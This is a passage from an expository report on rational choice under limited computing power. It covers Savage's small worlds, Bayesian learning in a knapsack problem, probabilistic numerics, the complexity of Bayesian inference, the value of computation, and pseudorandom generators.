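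A person could instead build a small world for the digit bet by ignoring what they know about square roots and treating the digit as one of ten equally likely possibilities. Savage called a small world that obeys the axioms a "real microcosm" only if its probabilities agree with those of the larger world. He thought there was little danger of being misled by one that failed this condition, but he admitted that he could not define a usable test for it. The small world for the digit bet fails the condition because it gives the named digit a probability of one in ten, while any larger world that includes the definition of √2 gives it zero or one.

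## Bayes' law and learning by calculation

Bossaerts and colleagues' second argument against Savage's framework is that Bayes' law works well for learning about chance but poorly for learning the answer to a hard problem. They compare two simulations in which a person has thirty trials to find out which of ten securities will pay $1. In one, which securities pay is random, while in the other it follows from the values and weights of the ten items in the knapsack problem.

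### Signals about chance

The first simulation uses ten copies of the security described earlier, each with its own signals, which are right 70 percent of the time. A positive signal is 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as likely if the security will pay as if it will not. By Bayes' law, a positive signal therefore multiplies the odds of payment by 7/3, and a negative signal multiplies them by 3/7. Seven positive signals and three negative ones give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. With 21 positive and 9 negative signals, the odds are (7/3)¹², or about 26,000 to 1, as in the earlier example.

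An unlucky run of signals can mislead the person, but not often. For any one security, the chance that wrong signals outnumber right ones after 30 trials is about 0.6 percent, and it roughly halves with every eight further signals. In the simulation, the valuations of the three securities that will pay out soon separate from the rest. Bossaerts and colleagues accept that Bayes' law is the best way to process this evidence, and the arithmetic is easy.

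### Knapsacks packed at random

In the second simulation, the securities on items 2, 5 and 8 will pay, because those items make up the best set. The person starts by giving each item a 50 percent chance of belonging to it. In each trial they pack items at random until the knapsack is full, add up the value and compare it with the best set so far. The better of the two sets provides the signals: 1 for each item in it and 0 for every other item. In trial t the person then calculates

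new belief = (t − 1)/t × old belief + 1/t × signal.

After thirty trials these beliefs are still rising and falling, and it is unclear which securities will pay.

The formula is a running average, which is a sensible way to estimate how often a coin lands heads, but here it gives the share of trials in which an item belonged to the best set so far. Suppose that for the first 19 trials the best set is items 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8, worth 372, and that in trial 20 a person draws items 2, 5 and 8, worth 375. After trial 30, the belief is 1 for item 8, 19/30 = 0.63 for items 1, 3, 4 and 6, and 11/30 = 0.37 for items 2 and 5. A person who then buys the three securities with the highest beliefs will earn $1, but would have earned $3 by buying the securities on the items in the best set they had found. Items 2 and 5 do not overtake items 1, 3, 4 and 6 until trial 39.

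Bossaerts and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not use the true likelihoods, the probabilities of each observation under each hypothesis about the best set. They think this doesn't matter, because Savage lets people start with any prior, and they add that a person could know the true likelihoods only by knowing the solution. But Savage lets people choose only the prior, and Bayes' law determines every later probability from there. No prior leads to the beliefs in this simulation. In the first trial the old belief has a weight of zero, so after one random draw the person is certain about all ten items. A probability of 1 then falls as soon as a better set turns up, although Bayes' law allows this only after an event that the person had given no chance at all.

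*Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (Cockayne, Oates and colleagues, 2017) counts a numerical method as Bayesian only if it infers something unknown from data within the Bayesian framework. The running average doesn't meet this standard, so the second simulation doesn't test Bayes' law.

### How long random draws take

Bossaerts and colleagues also calculate how many trials a person would need to draw the best set by luck. A set is full if none of the remaining items fits, and there are 82 full sets. They put the chance of drawing the best one at 1/82 per trial and report a chance of about 5 percent within 30 trials and 95 percent after about 400. These figures don't follow from 1/82 and are inconsistent with each other. A 5 percent chance within 30 trials implies a chance of 1 in 585 per trial, and reaching 95 percent would then take about 1,750 trials.

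The correct figures depend on how the person draws the items. If they add items one at a time and stop at the first one that doesn't fit, they get items 2, 5 and 8 only when these are the first three drawn, which has a probability of 3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8 = 1/120. If they skip items that don't fit and keep drawing, the probability rises to 1/100.

| Method | Chance per trial | Chance within 30 trials | Trials for a 95% chance |
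|---|---|---|---|
| Figures from Bossaerts and colleagues | 1/82 | 5% | about 400 |
| Each full set equally likely | 1/82 | 31% | 245 |
| Items one at a time, passing over those that don't fit | 1/100 | 26% | 299 |
| Items one at a time, stopping at the first that doesn't fit | 1/120 | 22% | 358 |
| Full sets in random order, without repeats | – | 37% | 78 |

So random draws do better than Bossaerts and colleagues report, but their conclusion still holds. Someone who lists all 82 full sets is sure to have the best one after 82 trials, while someone who draws at random may find it much sooner but can't tell that it is the best.

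### A Bayesian who remembers

A proper Bayesian would at least remember which sets they had tried. Suppose a person initially regards every ordering of the 82 sets from best to worst as equally likely. Statisticians call this prior exchangeable because swapping any two sets leaves it unchanged. The person tries two sets, A and B, and finds that A is worth more.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability that A beats B | Posterior |
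|---|---|---|---|
| A is the best set | 1/82 | 1 | 2/82 |
| B is the best set | 1/82 | 0 | 0 |
| Some particular other set is the best | 1/82 | 1/2 | 1/82 |

The person can fill in the likelihoods in the third column without knowing the solution. Bayes' law transfers the loser's probability to the winner. The same happens in each later trial, so after the person has tried n different sets, the best one so far is optimal with probability n/82.

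These probabilities also determine the prices of the securities. Item 8 is in 27 of the 82 sets, so the security on it is worth 33 cents at the start. Suppose that after 30 trials the best set so far is items 2, 5 and 8, and that 10 of the 30 sets contained item 8. The best set so far is optimal with probability 30/82. Otherwise, one of the 52 untried sets is optimal, and 17 of those contain item 8. The security is now worth (30 + 17)/82, or 57 cents.

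This learning is coherent but slow. In the first simulation, each signal multiplies the odds, while here each trial only adds 1/82 to a probability. In a problem with a billion billion full sets, a billion trials would give the person a one in a billion chance of having found the best set.

### Ruling out sets without trying them

A person can do much better by reasoning about sets they have not tried. Items 1 to 5, the first five by value per unit of weight, are worth 322 and leave 42 units of capacity. If the person could cut item 6, which weighs 75 and is worth 105, a piece weighing 42 would add 42/75 × 105 = 58.8, for a total of 380.8. This is the highest possible total when items can be cut. Being able to cut items can't lower the highest possible total, so no set of whole items is worth more than 380.8.

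Once the person has found items 2, 5 and 8, worth 375, they can use the same calculation to rule out large groups of sets at once.

- Without item 2, the best filling with one cut item is worth 374.6. This rules out 47 of the 82 full sets.
- With item 10, it is worth 375.9. Values are whole numbers, so no such set can be worth more than 375, which rules out another 13.
- A set that weighs 261 or less is worth at most 375.2. Of the 22 full sets that remain, only items 2, 5 and 8 weigh more than that.

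Three short calculations and a check of 22 weights prove that 375 is the maximum. Computer scientists call this method branch and bound, and people seem to search more like this than by random sampling. Each trial in the previous example ruled out one set, but the first calculation here rules out 47 because it uses the fact that a set's value is the sum of its items' values.

Bayes' law is compatible with this. Someone who learns that no set without item 2 can win gives those sets a probability of zero and scales up the probabilities of the rest, as Hacking and Pettigrew recommend. But they use deduction, not Bayes' law, to identify the sets that cannot win.

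### Where the fault lies

Random sampling causes part of the slowness. A person who draws with repeats needs 245 trials for a 95 percent chance of success, while one who keeps a list of past draws needs 78. Savage's axioms don't require anyone to sample at random or to forget what they have tried. Choosing what to calculate next is a decision like any other, and a defender of Savage would say the person should make it by expected utility.

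With the exchangeable prior, however, this advice makes no difference. Igel and Toussaint explain why in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Suppose a collection of functions is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling which option has which value always gives a function in the collection. If the functions are all equally likely, all search methods that never try the same option twice do equally well on average. An exchangeable prior treats all shuffles as equally likely, so a person who holds it has no reason to try one untested set before another. According to *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021), even knowing how many of the untested sets have each value would not help them.

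A person who knows the items' values and weights has no good reason to hold such a prior. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) points out that a uniform prior over functions gives almost all its weight to nearly random functions, and the value of a knapsack is nothing like a random function of its contents. The paper favors a "universal" prior, which gives more weight to functions that short computer programs can produce. But in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) warns against using a prior of this type for mathematics, because nobody can compute it and so it can't be the right compromise between accuracy and effort.

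The other extreme is a prior that takes into account everything the person knows about the ten items. It gives items 2, 5 and 8 a probability of 1, so the person has nothing left to learn. A useful prior has to lie in between, with enough structure to guide the search but not so much that setting it up means solving the problem.

Often it is unclear what such a prior would be. MacFie recalls that the logician Kurt Gödel discussed the statement that, for every n, at least one digit of π between the n-th and the n²-th is not zero. Gödel suggested that its probability approaches 1 as one checks it for larger and larger n. George Boolos asked how one would calculate this probability, and for which n it would exceed 0.999. Answering with Bayes' law requires a probability that the statement would pass each check if it were false, and no list of 82 equally likely hypotheses provides one.

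So the simulation does not show that Bayes' law is at fault, but Bossaerts and colleagues have a point that doesn't depend on the simulation. Savage's axioms guarantee that a person's choices are consistent, but not that the person will learn quickly. An organism that must adapt fast to survive may do better by learning quickly, even if its choices are inconsistent.

### Probabilities that guide a calculation

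Numerical analysts have developed priors of the in-between type. *Probabilistic Integration* (2015) traces the philosophy behind this work to a few papers from 1972 to 1992. One is by Joseph Kadane, who later worked with Seidenfeld and Schervish on rates of incoherence.

*Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (Hennig, Osborne and Girolami, 2015) explains the approach with the area under the curve f(x) = exp(−sin²(3x) − x²). A computer can evaluate f at any point in nanoseconds, but there is no simple formula for the area. The person starts with a prior over possible curves and evaluates f at some points. Because the evaluations are exact, the likelihood is zero for any curve that misses one of these points and equal for all the others. The remaining curves give a probability distribution for the area, with a best estimate and a margin of error. Under a prior that favors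 continuous but jagged curves, the best estimate is the one from the trapezoid rule, which joins the points with straight lines and adds up the areas underneath. A smoother prior gives a different rule.

Good's Stooge had to hide what he was measuring, but here the person knows the formula for f and still assigns probability to other curves. They are incoherent by de Finetti's test, but not by Hacking's standard as long as they have not worked out what the formula implies.

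The accuracy of the margin of error depends on the prior. When Hennig and colleagues used the jagged prior for the smooth curve above, the actual error shrank much faster than the estimated one. When they used a prior for very smooth curves on a jagged curve, the estimated error was too small. Unlike someone who is unsure about the weather, a person who is unsure about f can inspect the program that defines it and choose a better prior, for example by checking how many times f is differentiable.

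A numerical method of this kind needs a prior, a likelihood and a rule for choosing the next point. Bayes' law covers only how to use the first two. The second simulation replaces all three with something cruder, a running average and random packing. Hennig and colleagues also object to random sampling, because it adds uncertainty to a procedure meant to remove it and takes four times as many points to halve the error. With the trapezoid rule on a smooth curve, halving the spacing between points cuts the error to about a quarter. Random sampling has the advantage that it copes with very irregular functions. But in a test from astronomy, an integral over 19 variables for a model of a star with two planets, a Bayesian method that chose its own points reached a precise answer much sooner than random sampling, even counting the time it spent choosing them.

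Bayesian optimization applies the same idea to finding the maximum of a function. After each evaluation, the prior and the data give every untested point x an estimate μ(x) and a margin σ(x). Iwazaki (2025), in *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret*, studies a rule that next tries the point where μ(x) + B·σ(x) is highest, where B is a known limit on how irregular the function is. The rule favors points with high estimates and points with wide margins. Iwazaki proved that for sufficiently smooth functions, the shortfall from the maximum, summed over all the points tried, stays below a fixed limit however long the search continues. For any function within the limit B, the true value is always within B·σ(x) of the estimate, so the guarantee holds whether or not anyone believes the prior. Iwazaki also notes that looking for a guarantee is "hopeless" without assumptions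 about the function.

A related rule, Thompson sampling, draws a whole function at random from the posterior and tries the point where that function is highest. In *Convergence Rates of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling for Efficient Global Optimization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (December 2026) proved how fast it approaches the maximum of a fixed function that can be evaluated exactly. They also found that capping the random functions, so that none rises above what the limit B allows, makes the method as fast as any method can be. With this cap, for one variable and a common smoothness assumption, the worst-case gap between the maximum and the best point found shrinks in proportion to N^(−5/2), where N is the number of evaluations. Doubling N cuts the gap to less than a fifth. With ten variables and the same smoothness, halving the gap takes sixteen times as many evaluations. Since the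 function is fixed, all the randomness comes from the method. Random draws are therefore not a problem in themselves, as long as they are based on what the person has already learned.

*Bernstein–von Mises theorems for Bayesian probabilistic numerics* (Gaudlitz and Wang, 2026) proves a similar result for differential equations, that a Bayesian's probabilities close in on the true solution at nearly the best possible rate. However, the proof assumes that each evaluation contains random noise, so the uncertainty comes partly from chance.

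These methods suit functions that are slow to evaluate, such as the output of a simulation that runs for hours, and the theorems count only evaluations. In the knapsack problem, evaluating a set takes only a few additions, but the whole difficulty is knowing which set to evaluate. *Acquisition Function-Guided Generation for Bayesian Optimization over Discrete Spaces* (2026) notes that when the options are combinations of discrete parts, choosing the next one to try is generally a hard optimization problem. Using Bayesian optimization on a large knapsack could therefore mean solving another hard problem at each step.

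### When applying Bayes' law is the hard part

The first simulation is easy because the ten securities are independent, and each signal changes the odds on one of them by a fixed factor. When many unknowns depend on one another, applying Bayes' law can be as hard as any problem in this report so far.

The standard way to describe such dependence is a Bayesian network, which lists the variables and specifies each one's probabilities given the variables that directly influence it. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that calculating probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. The proof uses the same idea as the ticket that pays if a series of coin tosses satisfies a 3-SAT problem. The tosses and the clauses become variables of the network, and a final variable is true when all the clauses are true. With n coins, the probability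 that this final variable is true is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so calculating it would show whether a solution exists.

Tossing the coins thousands of times and counting how often all the clauses come out true would estimate the probability of the final variable to within a percent or so. But Bayes' law also requires conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the first coin landed heads given that all the clauses are true. If only one series of tosses in a billion billion satisfies all the clauses, thousands of samples will almost certainly contain no case to count.

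In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating conditional probabilities is also NP-hard. To see why, suppose someone could always estimate them to within 0.4. They estimate the chance that the first coin landed heads, given that all the clauses are true. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the true probability is at least 0.1, so some solution has heads for that coin, and they fix it as heads. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below 0.9, so some solution has tails, and they fix it as tails. They add this result to the evidence and go on to the next coin. If the problem has a solution, they will have found one by the last coin. A fast method for these rough estimates would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Allowing the method to use random numbers wouldn't help, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm.

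In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, a 2011 letter to cognitive scientists, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij use results like these to argue against the claim that the brain approximates Bayesian calculations it could not carry out exactly. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, such as the combination of diseases that best accounts for a patient's symptoms. This is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest. Researchers often find approximate methods fast and accurate when they run them on a computer, but Kwisthout and colleagues attribute this to the inputs used, since the methods work well only for some. They recommend stating which restrictions on the input make the calculation tractable, and then checking whether the situations people face satisfy them.

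One such restriction concerns the shape of the network. Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that exact calculation is tractable if the network is close enough to a tree and each variable has few possible values. The ten-item knapsack can be written as a chain that goes through the items in order and tracks only the total weight so far, a number from 0 to 265. Working along the chain amounts to filling in the earlier table of about 2,700 entries, and it has the same drawback when the weight limit has many digits.

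The other restriction is on the probabilities. Huggins describes a later result by Dagum and Luby, a fast randomized method for networks without extreme probabilities. Each value of a variable has a highest and a lowest probability over all the settings of the variables that influence it, and the method is fast if the ratio of the highest to the lowest is never too large. In the first simulation, a positive signal has a probability of 0.7 if the security will pay and 0.3 if it will not, so the ratio is only 7/3. In a network that represents a calculation, the result of each step has a probability of either 0 or 1 given the inputs, so the ratio is infinite and the guarantee of speed does not apply.

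## Deciding how long to think

A person who is unsure of the result of a calculation can often remove the doubt by doing the calculation. So besides choosing the $100 or the box, a person offered the digit bet has a third option, to work out the digit first. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), I. J. Good proposed in 1968 that a chess player could decide in this way which lines of play to examine. Good later used the name "Type II rationality" for maximizing expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by thinking.

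Suppose a person gives each of the ten digits a probability of one in ten, as Hacking allows, and their utility equals dollars. Without computing, they take the box, which is worth $180 to them. If they knew the digit, they would take the $100 if it was the named digit and the box otherwise, for an expected payoff of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 200 = $190. Computing the digit is therefore worth at most $10. The computation takes tens of millions of operations with pencil and paper, so it is worthwhile only if each operation costs less than a ten-thousandth of a cent.

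The $10 value of knowing the digit depends on how the two options compare. If the person thought there was an even chance that the digit was the named one, the box and the cash would each be worth $100, and knowing the digit would be worth $50. If they thought the chance was one in a hundred, knowing the digit would be worth only $1, because they would almost certainly still take the box after learning it.

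### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory of how long to think in the late 1980s. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision if the person does it and then continues in the best way, minus the utility lost to all the computing involved. The person should stop and act when no computation has a positive value.

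Hay and colleagues write the expected net payoff of a plan for thinking as

E[max μᵢ − c·N],

where N is the number of steps the person takes before stopping, c is the cost of a step, and μᵢ is the expected utility of option i given what they have learned by then. They prove that under the best plan, the average number of steps is at most the value of knowing everything divided by c.

This limit is useful even to someone who has no probabilities. In the ten-item knapsack, the calculation with one cut item shows that no set is worth more than 380. A person who has found items 1 to 5, worth 322, can gain at most 58 by searching further, and one who has found the set worth 372 can gain at most 8. If each minute of searching reduces the payoff by 4 units, the second person should not plan to search for more than two minutes on average.

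The limit applies only to the average. Suppose one ticket wins $100 with probability 1/2, and another wins $100 with a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, which seem equally likely. The person can simulate the second ticket on a computer for 50 cents a run. Their best plan is to stop as soon as wins and losses differ by two, which takes 3.6 runs on average. But after two runs, wins and losses are equal with probability 4/9 (Hay and colleagues give 1/3), and the person is back where they started, except for the dollar they have spent. They should carry on, because they can't get the dollar back. In about one case in 660 they will spend at least $9 without having made a mistake, even though knowing the true probability would have been worth only $8.33 at the start.

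A common shortcut, the myopic rule, is to look only one step ahead. Hay and colleagues prove that computing is best whenever this rule recommends it, but following the rule often means stopping too early. In the digit bet, someone following it would never start, because the first line of a square-root calculation gives no information about the 10,000th digit.

They also warn against borrowing rules from problems in which every trial has real stakes. A doctor who tries a poor treatment harms a patient, while someone who adds up the value of a poor knapsack loses only a little time. People who follow rules designed for the first kind of problem will too rarely examine options that look bad, and those rules have no stopping condition.

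### A preference that depends on the prize

Charging for thinking violates P4, the axiom that the event a person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. Suppose a person can choose between two tickets with the same prize, W. One pays if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 7, and the other pays if a random event with a 15 percent chance occurs. Computing the digit costs $5.

A person who does not compute the digit takes the chance ticket, which is worth 0.15W. A person who computes it takes the digit ticket if the digit is 7 and the chance ticket otherwise, which is worth 0.1W + 0.9 × 0.15W = 0.235W before the cost of computing. Computing therefore gains 0.085W, which exceeds its $5 cost if the prize W is above about $59.

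Suppose the digit is 7. The person takes the chance ticket when the prize is $10, but computes the digit and takes the digit ticket when the prize is $100. By P4, an observer would conclude from the first choice that the person thinks the chance event is more likely than the digit being 7, and from the second that they think it is less likely. If the digit is not 7, the person takes the chance ticket both times, but a ticket on the true digit would produce the same reversal. The order of the offers also matters, because someone who has already computed the digit for the $100 prize will use it when the prize is $10.

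The same thing happens if the $5 pays for a phone call to find out who won a race. Decision theorists handle this by making the call part of the act, and they can treat computing the same way.

| Plan | Wins W if | Cost | Net worth at W = $10 | Net worth at W = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the chance ticket | the chance event occurs | $0 | $1.50 | $15.00 |
| Take the digit ticket | the digit is 7 | $0 | $1.00 | $10.00 |
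| Compute, then choose | the digit is 7 or the chance event occurs | $5 | −$2.65 | $18.50 |

This restores the axiom. P4 compares bets with the same two payoffs, and the chance ticket beats the digit ticket at every prize. The third plan pays W − 5 or −5, so P4 does not apply when comparing it with the others. The person maximizes expected utility with the same probabilities at both prizes.

P4 let an observer infer beliefs from choices between tickets, but those choices are no longer enough. Someone who sees the person leave with the digit ticket can't tell whether the person computed the digit first, unless they also watch the person think. Effort is also now part of the consequences, so the ranking that P1 requires includes an act under which the person has spent an hour on arithmetic if it rains and has not if it stays dry. The probabilities in the table also still depend on treating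 as possible nine values that the digit of √2 could not have.

### Choosing a program

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, build such plans into the theory from the start. The person chooses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer program, and the machine chooses the act. Utility depends on the result and on the machine's complexity, which can stand for its running time, its use of memory or how hard it is to think of. If machine M receives input t in state s, it produces the action O(M, s, t) with complexity C(M, s, t). The expected utility of M is

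Σ Pr(s, t)·u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)),

where the sum runs over all states and inputs.

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) uses as its main example a person without a computer who sees a number and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. The paper points out that for any given number, the best machine is either the one that immediately prints "prime" or the one that immediately prints "not prime", but the person doesn't know which. To represent this uncertainty, the model includes states in which a number is prime although it really is not, and states in which a program finishes sooner than it really would. These are impossible worlds again, but here the theorist supplies them and their probabilities instead of deriving them from choices, as Lipman did in 1999.

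What the person should do depends heavily on those probabilities. Fewer than 4 percent of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ are prime, so if the number is picked at random, answering "not prime" without thinking is worth about $925. Passing makes sense only if the person thinks the number is about as likely to be prime as not.

Halpern and Pass use the model to explain why people give early evidence too much weight. Suppose a person wins $100 for correctly guessing whether a security will pay, each signal is right 70 percent of the time, and reading a signal takes $2 worth of effort. The best plan is to stop as soon as one answer is three signals ahead, at which point it is about 93 percent likely to be right. Someone whose first three signals are positive therefore never looks at the fourth, even if all the later ones are negative. (Halpern and Pass describe the person as reading a fixed number of signals,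 which is right only if they have to decide in advance how many to read.)

The same plan can lead two people to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Ann has already seen one positive signal and Bob one negative signal. Both are then offered two positive signals followed by four negative ones. After the first two, Ann has seen three more positive signals than negative ones, so she stops and bets that the security will pay. Bob has seen only one more positive than negative, so he reads on, and after all six signals he bets that it won't. Each is about 93 percent sure, and neither has reasoned badly. Stubborn people would behave the same way, so a test of this explanation would have to vary the effort of reading and see whether people read more when it takes less.

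The model can also be used to value information that makes a search easier. Halpern and Pass imagine a safe that contains a secret worth $1 million and has a combination of 40 binary digits. A person with time to try 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, has an expected gain of about 95 cents. If they learn the first 20 digits, they are sure to open the safe. On the usual definition this information is worthless, because it does not change the probabilities of what the secret might be.

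### Deciding how to decide

If finding the best act takes too much work, finding the best program for choosing an act may take even more. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, accept that calculating the probabilities in their model may itself take a lot of computation. They ask what "optimal" would mean for a person who does not have those probabilities yet.

In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing time among several problems is as hard as the knapsack problem. Their proof turns each item in a knapsack into a problem to think about. In the ten-item knapsack, item 8 has a weight of 116 and a value of 160, so thinking about problem 8 saves nothing for 116 minutes and then a dollar a minute for 160 minutes. The other nine problems follow the same pattern. A person with 640 minutes (the weight limit of 265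 plus the best value of 375) can save $375 only by finishing problems 2, 5 and 8 and ignoring the rest. So even someone who knows exactly what each minute of thought will achieve has to solve the knapsack problem to plan their time.

The hardness result depends on the delay before the savings begin. If each further minute on a problem never saved more than the one before, planning would take only polynomial time. Conitzer and Sandholm defend the assumption of a delay on the grounds that many algorithms have a setup phase in which nothing improves. They also prove that choosing which option to examine first is NP-hard, even if a single test settles each option's value.

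Scoring each computation separately does not solve the problem, because the best computation can depend on what other options are available. Hay and colleagues show this with a small example, given here in dollars. Option A is worth either −$150 or $150, and option B is worth either $25 or $175, with equal chances. Finding out the value of either costs $20. If there is no other good option, the person should examine A first. If a third option certain to be worth $100 is added, they should examine B first.

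Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asked whether a theorist may assume that people choose the best procedure. His example is a choice between $100 and a payment that is $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. At first the options are the two payments, and the states describe the person's uncertainty about them. The theorist then adds procedures to the options. Each procedure specifies what to compute, what to do after each result and which payment to take. The person may be unsure about these too, for example about whether their calculator can handle the number, so the theorist adds states for this uncertainty. That creates further options, such as buying a book of algorithms, which bring further uncertainty.

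Lipman looked for a fixed point, meaning a set of options and a set of states such that the states cover all the person's uncertainty about the options, and the options include every available way to reduce that uncertainty. Going through all the finite levels (1, 2, 3 and so on) is not always enough to reach one. Combining these levels allows a new procedure that does a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on. This procedure doesn't belong to any single level, so the theorist has to continue with levels beyond the finite ones, numbered with infinite ordinals.

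Lipman proved that this process reaches a fixed point. A single procedure can produce only a limited number of different sequences of results, and he assumes a limit, possibly infinite, on how many parts of the uncertainty one computation can draw on. So after enough levels, no procedure can combine enough earlier levels to create anything new. Without such a limit there would be no fixed point, because every set of states would give rise to another computation, and there are always more sets of states than states. The ordinary sequence of levels is enough if the limit is finite, each computation has finitely many possible results, and there is a maximum number of steps.

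A model can therefore have people choose badly among acts and still assume, without inconsistency, that they pick what seems best to them from a set of options that includes every way of thinking further. Savage suspected that taking the effort of thinking into account might lead to paradox, but in Lipman's model it does not.

The theorem settles very little for the person making the choice. It doesn't determine, for example, whether the 10,000th digit of √2 is worth computing. The proof shows that a fixed point exists without constructing one, and it takes the person's perceptions as given. Lipman doesn't explain how those perceptions arise from the facts of the problem, and he stresses that details of presentation can affect them. Someone with a list of 45,000 strategies would probably notice that the second is always better than the first, but might miss this if the better one were in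 the 20,000th row. He also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

### When the best way to think is too hard to find

Bossaerts and colleagues extend their objection to Savage to this approach. Most models of how the brain allocates effort assume that people find the best balance between a task's rewards and the effort of thinking about it, but finding that balance is often a hard computation too. In *Computational complexity and human decision-making*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2017) argue that most models of decision-making and of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, are intractable. Russell and Wefald themselves noted that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, according to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018).

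The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths defend the assumption of optimal effort as a research method. Their *Resource-rational analysis* is subtitled "understanding human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources". Lieder (2020) describes the method as specifying the purpose of a mental process and the resources available, then deriving the mechanism from these.

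This suggests a reply to the complaint, since the researcher does the optimizing rather than the person deciding. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* suggests that people's rules of thumb may be adaptations to their environment and to their limited time and computing power. On this view, someone who packs a knapsack in order of value per unit of weight does so because the rule has worked well for them in similar problems, and they need never have compared it with every other rule.

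The reply only partly succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues' objection to evolutionary explanations applies to any adaptation that always finds the best rule. Adaptation more plausibly finds good rules, not always the best ones, but then the optimum is only a benchmark for judging people and not a description of them. The psychologist Rahnev also objects that the truly rational strategy is intractable to compute, and adds that people fall short of it even in the simplest laboratory tasks. He quotes Lieder and Griffiths's admission that their method is hard to apply to real decisions, where people have far more options and often don't know what they are.

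The approach can give useful advice even when it falls short of the optimum. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* points out that some thought about what to compute can be better than either none or a search for the perfect plan. In tests on Go, approximate rules from Hay and colleagues led to better moves than a standard rule that ignores the difference between simulated and real trials.

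### Cutting the tree short

*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond 2025) represents a person's limited ability to calculate as a limit on their model of the decision. A decision tree lists the choices and uncertain events that can follow one another. A fully rational person would work backward from the ends of the branches, taking the average value at each uncertain event and the highest value at each choice. Nobody can do this for chess. A player can instead cut off the branches after a few moves, estimate the value that the full calculation would have given at each cut, and work backward from those estimates.

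Hammond had earlier derived expected utility from conditions on how people choose in complete decision trees. His main result is that these derivations still hold for truncated trees, with the estimates in place of the missing branches. They also hold for "enlivened" trees, which may grow in ways the person can only partly foresee, as when Circe tells Odysseus about the Sirens. He calls this bounded Bayesian rationality. He thinks satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling for something good enough, makes more sense for choosing a model than for choosing an act within one.

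In the ten-item knapsack, a person might first decide whether to pack item 8 and cut the tree there. Suppose they estimate each branch by the highest total they could reach if they could pack part of one item, which is 380.8 without item 8 and 376.6 with it. They leave item 8 out and can then reach at most 367, although packing it would have allowed 375. Their choice is rational in Hammond's sense, because his theorem does not require good estimates. Hammond accepts that full rationality would require a person to justify these estimates, as well as their utilities and probabilities. He suggests improving the estimates with methods such as Monte Carlo tree search, in which a chess or Go program plays out many random continuations from a position and averages the results.

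## When a hard question cannot be told from a random one

Hammond's theory sets no standard for the estimates that replace a full calculation, but complexity theorists have one. They can show, under one widely believed assumption, that for some hard questions nobody with limited computing power can do noticeably better than by treating the answer as a coin toss.

### A coin toss that is already decided

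A pseudorandom generator is a function that turns a short string of random bits, the seed, into a much longer string in which no efficient algorithm can find any regularity. Suppose a bettor knows how a generator works but not its 128-bit seed. The bettor has seen the first 1,000 bits of the output and can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the next bit is 1. There are far more 1,000-bit strings than seeds, so almost certainly only one seed fits what the bettor has seen, and that seed determines the next bit.

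The bettor therefore has all the information they need and lacks only the computation. Trying all 2¹²⁸ seeds at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. If the generator is good, no other method is fast enough to help, and the bettor can do no better than value the ticket at 50 cents.

The exact definition compares the generator's output with real coin tosses. Let A be any polynomial-time algorithm that reads a string and answers yes or no. For a seed of n bits, the gap

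|Pr(A answers yes to the generator's output) − Pr(A answers yes to coin tosses)|

must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/nᵈ for every fixed d. Two sources of strings that meet this condition are computationally indistinguishable.

The definition rules out successful betting because a successful bettor's guesses could be used to distinguish the generator's bits from coin tosses. Someone who guessed the generator's next bit correctly 60 percent of the time would be right only 50 percent of the time about coin tosses. Andrew Yao proved the converse in 1982, that any successful test can be used to bet successfully. Suppose a test's rate of yes answers differs by δ between the generator's m-bit strings and strings of m coin tosses. If we replace the generator's bits with coin tosses one at a time, some replacement must change that rate by at least δ/m, and the test then helps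 to predict that bit.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm can reverse it on more than a negligible share of inputs. Multiplying two large primes is the classic candidate, since there is no published polynomial-time method for recovering the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. Aaronson notes that the existence of pseudorandom generators implies P ≠ NP, which is also unproven, and might be a stronger claim. The 3-SAT algorithm of 2026 is too slow to refute P ≠ NP.

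### Prices that limited bettors cannot beat

Most hard questions are not like fair coins. An odd number, for example, is more likely to be prime than an even one. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009) that suitable odds exist for every yes-or-no question, however hard.

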